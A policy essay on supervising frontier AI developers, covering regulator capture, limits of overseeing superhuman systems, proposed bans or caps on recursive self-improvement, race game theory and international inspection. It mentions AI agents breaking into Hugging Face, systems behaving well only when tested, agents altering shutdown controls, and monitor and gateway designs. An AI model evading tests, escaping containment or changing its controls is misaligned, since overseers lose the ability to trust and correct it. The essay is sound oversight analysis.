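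An AI supervisor's mandate should therefore require it to consider the harm caused by delay, and the law should set deadlines for its decisions. A supervisor that lets work continue unless it objects would probably do less damage than one that must approve every project. But an agency is partly right to worry more about accidents than about delay when the accident would be irreversible.

### Capture through pay and shared culture

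Wills thinks the risk of capture is particularly great in AI because companies have much more expertise than regulators and pay much more. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, while frontier developers have advertised research jobs at well over $300,000, excluding shares. Aviation shows that a regulator's staffing problems can last. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists recruiting, keeping and training inspectors among the FAA's continuing difficulties. In February 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had too few inspectors to oversee the safety risks in United's maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

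Higher pay could solve much of this. Paying 120 supervisors, twenty for each of six companies, an extra $300,000 each would cost $36 million a year. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary scale and could do the same here. Wills adds that government can offer people the authority to make decisions in the public interest, which companies can't. That will attract some people, but probably not enough on its own.

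Higher pay won't change the culture that supervisors share with the people they supervise. Frontier AI is a small field, so a good supervisor will often have studied or worked with those people. In the longer paper, Wills suggests precautions such as reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and appointing a devil's advocate.

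These precautions have drawbacks. A long ban on industry jobs would put off some of the best applicants, particularly young researchers who don't want to leave the field for good. An agency also loses knowledge when it moves staff, and a new team can be slow to start, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The agency could reduce that loss by replacing a few people at a time.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the state examiners were lenient where the local economy was weak, which suggests that the hope of a later job in the industry may not be the main danger. A national government that depends on AI companies for growth or military strength might be under similar pressure, and no rule about later employment would remove it. A fixed budget from a levy on the industry would help somewhat, because the government could not quietly weaken the supervisor by cutting its funds.

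### Arbitrary decisions

Bank examiners often disagree even with the same rules and established financial measures, so AI supervisors will probably disagree more. One team of supervisors might delay a model that a team at another company would have accepted. The companies would reasonably call this unfair, and the more careful developer could lose business because it happened to get the stricter team.

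An agency can find out how serious this is by using the bank study's method. It could occasionally give two teams the same evidence, ask for separate judgments, and publish how often the judgments differ. It could also compare several companies on one question, such as who can turn off the monitoring of internal agents.

Written reasons and a right of appeal would also help, but such protections can go too far. The Fed emphasized due process to improve supervision, but in some cases this made supervisors slower to act. It seems sensible to require less evidence for a two-day pause than for a six-month one.

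### Growth of the mandate

Any agency with good access to AI companies will receive requests to use that access for other purposes. Legislators may want it to look into privacy, discrimination, copyright or job losses. Wills warns that this could increase the burden on companies and draw attention away from the most serious risks.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure gives some reason to take the second danger seriously. Its supervisors issued dozens of findings on matters such as governance and technology, but they issued the formal finding on interest rates only four months before the bank failed. A team of twenty that had to cover every social problem with AI might similarly issue many correct findings and miss the most important problem.

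Congress could list the harms that the supervisor covers and require a vote to add another. It would also have to assign the remaining problems to agencies able to deal with them, or the pressure to expand the list would continue. A short list may omit the next serious danger, so it should probably restrict what supervisors can order more tightly than what they can ask about.

### Keeping the companies' secrets

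A supervisory agency would learn information that rval developers and foreign governments badly want. A spy who got into its systems might obtain every major developer's secrets without having to break into each company. An employee who later joined a competing developer could also take valuable knowledge there without copying any files.

The simplest precaution is for supervisors to examine model weights and other sensitive material on the company's premises and equipment, and take away only their conclusions. This limits the damage from a theft at the agency, but it means the company controls the machines supervisors work on.

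Supervisors may need logs that neither the company nor its agents can alter. As a partial solution, the company could send the agency a "hash" of each log as soon as it is written. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The agency could later check whether a log had been altered without keeping a copy of it. But a hash can't show that the log was accurate when it was written, so officials would still need to examine the software that produces the logs.

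### Advantages for established companies

Supervision can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If it costs each developer $20 million a year in fees and staff time, that is 2% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but 0.1% for one that spends $20 billion. Supervisors may also come to think that the leading companies' methods are the only safe ones, and judge newcomers against them.

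Hirtle and colleagues found that close supervision didn't noticeably slow banks' growth. This is only partly reassuring, because the finding covers existing banks and we can learn little from it about companies that never started. Legislators could charge fees in proportion to spending, exempt small developers, and phase in the full regime.

Regulating in stages creates its own risk when companies grow quickly. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the rules for smaller banks, then had a long transition before it had to meet all the stricter standards. An AI developer could go from harmless to dangerous in much less time, so a supervisor should be able to move a company to a stricter stage early if its models improve unexpectedly.

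### Political misuse

A government with the power to stop a company can use that power to threaten it. Officials might delay a model because its maker had criticised the president, or demand that the model give politically convenient answers. They could also ignore dangerous models made by a friendly company.

The usual protection against political interference is an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but this has become less dependable in the United States. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. Short orders, published criteria and quick access to a court offer more protection because they depend less on who runs the agency. A government may also interfere when there is no supervisor, as the Trump administration did with Fable and GPT-5.6, and a statute could make such pressure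 easier to challenge.

Courts are much better at reviewing an order than at noticing that an agency has not issued one. To detect favouritism, the agency could record every case in which its technical staff recommended intervention and a senior official refused, and send that record to a legislative committee in confidence. At the FAA, such a record might have revealed the managers' decisions before the crashes. It would not help much if the same party controlled the agency and the committee and neither wanted to look into the refusals.

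### When the overseer cannot understand the overseen

All these objections apply to some degree in banking or aviation, but advanced AI raises another one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption, because it had always been true.

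Rost's paper is about a superintelligent AI with authority over people, whereas an AI supervisor would be a group of people with authority over a company that has such an AI, but part of the argument still applies. A legislature can delegate work to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If an agent understands the people overseeing it much better than they understand it, they may still have the legal right to do these things but no longer be able to do them well.

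Although the FAA's engineers lacked information about MCAS, they could have understood the problem if Boeing had explained it. More staff and better access would have helped. But if an AI system designed its successor using ideas no person could follow, a supervisor could have every document and a thousand experts and still not know whether the design was safe.

Rost also finds that checks which are normally independent start to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. Suppose the company's safety team, an outside assessor, a supervisor and a judge each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about 1 in 600. If all four rely on the same explanation from an AI system, and that explanation is wrong one time in five, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5, and adding a fifth check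 that relies on it would not help.

Officials could still do some supervision even if they no longer understood how AI systems work. They could count chips, check whether a system has access to the internet, find out who can shut it down, and watch them do it. They could also judge a system by its record, as patients judge a doctor. However, a good record shows little about catastrophes that would happen at most once, and a system that recognised its tests might behave well only during them. As officials' understanding declined, they would have to rely less on judging a developer's reasons and more on restricting what its systems can do.

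Giving supervisors AI tools can work, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a short, well-understood program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have discovered. Rost also cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models. A supervisor might therefore use a model that people understand fairly well to examine a slightly more capable one, then use that one to examine the next.

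But nobody can yet write "this model is safe" as a theorem for a program to check, and the risk of error grows with each step in the chain. If each of five steps is 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is about 77% likely to be right. The odds could be worse if the models were trained on similar data and missed the same problems.

AI tools therefore replace one problem with another that may be easier. Officials would have to establish that a few tools were trustworthy, and they could test these slowly and much more thoroughly than they could test every new model. But tests with planted faults would cover only the kinds of fault that people knew how to plant, so they would not show how often the tools missed faults that no person would have recognised.

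People can still follow much of what AI agents do. OpenAI's staff eventually reconstructed how their agents broke into Hugging Face, largely from records people could read. A supervisor appointed now would have some time to develop and test its tools while people could still check many of the results. If it were appointed after people had lost that ability, it would have to accept tools it couldn't independently test.

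## Bans on self-improving AI, and competition between countries

People may eventually be unable to check AI that other AI has designed, so some campaigners and legislators think governments should stop companies from getting that far. They object that a regulator would give official approval to work nobody should be doing. Other critics object that a regulator would slow only the developers in its own country, allowing another country to take the lead.

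### What the proposals would restrict

News reports tend to describe the recent proposals as bans on recursive self-improvement, but most of them would limit it or make it conditional.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published a short statement on 28 September 2026 titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. In it, Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to limit self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also wanted governments to pay for hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

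Four days earlier, campaigners at the UN General Assembly had used similar wording. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for limits on self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the statement asks governments to build on these to create a common, independently verified threshold. An authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. This amounts to a supervisor with a fixed upper limit to enforce. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including the Future of Life Institute.

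Others go further and have separately called for a halt to frontier AI everywhere, as reported in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, uses the word "ban" for his planned Human Control Over AI Act. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so in practice it would turn into a licence. The agency would have auditors inside every frontier developer, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. As of late September, Khanna had released only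 a summary. Even if he introduces the bill this year, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

California legislators introduced four relevant bills on 7 December. One of them, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the senators' package as temporary.

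California's SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta, would slow AI self-improvement without banning it. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and developers would file monthly safety reports for independent verification. Mowshowitz adds that developers would have to wait before using a new model for AI research, and that officials might eventually limit capability itself. He supports the bill, but says that a year ago he would have been too worried about officials implementing it badly to do so.

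A cap on the share of chips used for self-improvement doesn't stop a developer from raising the total by buying more chips. A developer with a million chips and a 20% cap could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement. If it bought another million, it could use 400,000. Officials could halve the cap at the next quarterly adjustment, but they would have to keep lowering it as the developer bought more chips.

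None of the four bills is close to becoming law. The legislature will consider them in 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could also override some of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposed controls on development.

### Whether anyone could supervise a closed loop

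Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives the main argument for prohibition in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says that if AI systems can improve themselves or build their successors autonomously, "we will lose our ability to monitor, understand or control them". He attributes this view to most experts but doesn't cite a survey.

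Ginns and colleagues don't favour a moratorium, but they explain why he might be right. Supervision in aviation, finance and nuclear power has always assumed that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that someone is answerable for it. A closed loop, in which no person takes part, would undermine all three.

A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and stop the work before the problem passes to the next model. As AI improves itself faster, there is less time to do this, and the work gets harder to understand. Officials can therefore be sure of stopping the process only before it can run without people, and they may not recognise their last chance to do so. A ban would take effect well before that point. This seems a strong argument for a ban if the harm would be irreversible.

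A ban also makes the official's job easier in one respect, because the official has to show only that a project took place. Without a ban, a supervisor who wants to stop a project has to argue that it is too dangerous, which is difficult while nobody can measure a model's safety.

Inspectors enforcing a ban would need much the same access as a supervisor to find out whether self-improvement had taken place. Developers use coding agents for nearly everything, so an inspector would have to tell an agent that was repairing the payroll software from one that was rewriting the training process. That means reading logs, questioning staff and checking how the company uses its chips. Khanna's bill would provide this access by putting auditors inside the companies. A ban also needs a workable definition of self-improvement, which is hard to write. The part of Khanna's bill about models that change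 their own shutdown controls looks the easiest to apply, since an inspector can see whether a control has changed and who approved it.

Ginns and colleagues object to a moratorium mainly because it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and someone could verify compliance. They don't expect such an agreement. They propose instead making supervision fast enough to keep up with the AI. An AI model doing research would work in a sealed environment and could act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records each action and can block it. A monitoring model from a rival developer would check anything unusual, and any monitor could freeze the work immediately.

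On paper, this design stopped three of five imagined incidents before they took effect. Each incident was based on behaviour that researchers had seen in experiments. That is a respectable start for a new design, but it isn't good enough for a danger that society can't let happen even once. Automatic freezes also help more with speed than with understanding, since a monitor has to recognise a bad idea before it can freeze anything.

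Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He and the Future of Life Institute therefore agree that some form of self-improvement should be banned, but disagree about how close to it companies should be allowed to get.

### What the company leaders said in September

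Company leaders have also said they would like to develop AI more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that automated research could outpace people's understanding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. On 12 September the heads of the four largest developers made statements within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarised these statements as endorsing a slower pace, but the four leaders' positions differed.

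Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the improvement of its models, though he added that "pacing does not mean halting model training". He had changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had, but he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

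He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then developers in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first is the only step he committed Anthropic to taking unilaterally. The second needs government help, partly because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.

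Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the other three statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and committed his company to the same first step. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Rosenbacke and colleagues record no commitment from him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right but the details still needed work, which did not commit him to any particular limit.

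Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, later accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while telling investors it was a competitive advantage. That may be hypocrisy, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might do the same.

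### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each slow down or race. The benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total. If both go at the same pace, each gets 50, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 25% if both do. These numbers are invented.

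Each country's payoff is its share of the benefits minus its expected loss. If both slow down, for example, each gets 50 − (0.05 × 200), or 40. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 40, 40 | −10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B slows down, A gets 50 by racing and 40 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −10 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, although each would get 40 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or dishonest.

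Whether each country races depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Racing always adds 30 to a country's share and 10 percentage points to the risk. If the loss were above 300 instead of 200, the extra risk would outweigh the extra share, and each country would slow down whatever the other did. So a leader who believes the loss would far exceed the benefits can't justify racing just by pointing out that the rival is racing.

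The leader must also believe that slowing down alone would achieve very little. If A's restraint cut the risk only from 25% to 24% while B raced, A would keep racing unless the loss were above 3,000, thirty times the total benefits. Amodei similarly thinks that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, and that careful developers can make it safer. If he is right that others would build it less carefully, unilateral restraint might even raise the risk, though every competitor is tempted to believe that it is more careful than the others.

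Now suppose the two countries agree to slow down, and inspectors catch a country that cheats with probability *d*. If the other country responds by racing before the cheater has gained anything, the cheater gets 0. Cheating is then worth 50 × (1 − *d*) on average, compared with 40 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is the better choice only if *d* is below 20%, so inspectors could deter violations even if they missed most of them.

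However, they have to be quick. If they take long enough that a cheat who is caught still ends up with 30, they need to catch more than half the violations. If the cheat ends up with more than 40, even catching every violation won't deter cheating. Faster AI progress makes this worse, because a cheat gains more during each month of delay. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce while progress is still fairly slow.

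Anthropic's position in June fits this game well. Scientific American quotes the company as saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped "under the same conditions".

Companies face the same game, but theirs has a simpler solution. A national law can hold every domestic developer to the same pace, so none of them has to trust the others, though no government can do this for foreign developers.

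### How much of a lead supervision would cost

The objection about foreign competition is much stronger against a halt than against supervision. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and produce a new model every three months. If supervisors delayed each model by a week, the developers would lose four weeks a year, and their lead would last more than six years. The lead would last 18 months if each model were delayed by a month, and six months if development halted completely.

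These figures are based on the assumption that each delay also holds back the next model, while foreign developers keep their own pace. That is probably too pessimistic, because developers who are behind learn partly by copying the leaders, and would slow down somewhat if there were less to copy. Supervision could also protect a lead by making models harder to steal. But if AI research is accelerating, the progress lost to a week's delay grows each year.

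### What governments have done

Governments have agreed more readily that AI should remain under human control than on how to enforce it. In September more than 27 heads of state and government signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which calls for this. Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone, but wanted binding oversight. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already written to countries and developers urging them to rein in the technology, as The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports.

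Trump, by contrast, told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" the idea of a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A week later he gathered technology executives at the White House for a voluntary accord. Basu described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

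Yet the same administration has opened a dialogue with China on AI and announced a channel for reporting incidents. The channel is a useful start, since a warning about escaped agents could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't do much to verify a slowdown, because each country reports only what it chooses to.

China may also see less to gain from a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes China in its headline as calling the companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic". That description is hostile but not absurd, because a real agreement might preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when they signed it, whereas the game above gives both countries equal shares if they slow down together.

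Britain hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks matter most for competition between countries, but the compact is still a proposal, and its effect would depend on who did the checking and whether the United States and China gave them access.

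### National supervisors as part of an inspection system

A national supervisor could help countries check compliance with an agreement, though it can't replace one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes a plan based on international controls on nuclear material. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers. An international agency would then monitor these national regimes, and a country without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips.

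The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works in a similar way. A country keeps its own accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check them. Without national officials to keep the accounts, the inspectors would have far more to do.

Belfield thinks AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could also check how a data centre uses its chips without seeing its work. They would send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run might answer late. If 1% of the chips were secretly in use and each of these failed the challenge, testing 300 chips would give auditors about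 a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This method suits a limit on large training runs better than a limit on self-improvement. It can show that a chip is busy, but not whether the agents running on it are answering customers or designing a successor. Belfield assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and says his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. Self-improvement might produce such algorithms. Checking a limit on self-improvement would therefore require people who could see the agents' work, and national supervisors would already have that access.

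A rival government would have little reason to take their word for it. International inspectors could accompany the supervisors or check a random sample of their records, but companies would resist showing research logs to people who might pass them to a competitor. Nuclear rivals have overcome similar fears. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, and they may not be able to read a research log without learning the method it describes.

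Inspectors can also miss sites that a country doesn't declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. A data centre with a million chips would be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity, but if algorithms improved, a much smaller one might be enough to develop self-improving AI.

Belfield and Amodei also differ over what to offer China. Belfield would use access to chips as a reward for accepting inspection. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave the United States with less to offer in negotiations. Either approach would become less effective as China learned to make better chips.

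Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too long if AI companies automate most of their research by 2028. But two national supervisors could start before their countries agree on everything, by exchanging methods for checking logs and testing those methods on invented data, without either seeing the other country's secrets.
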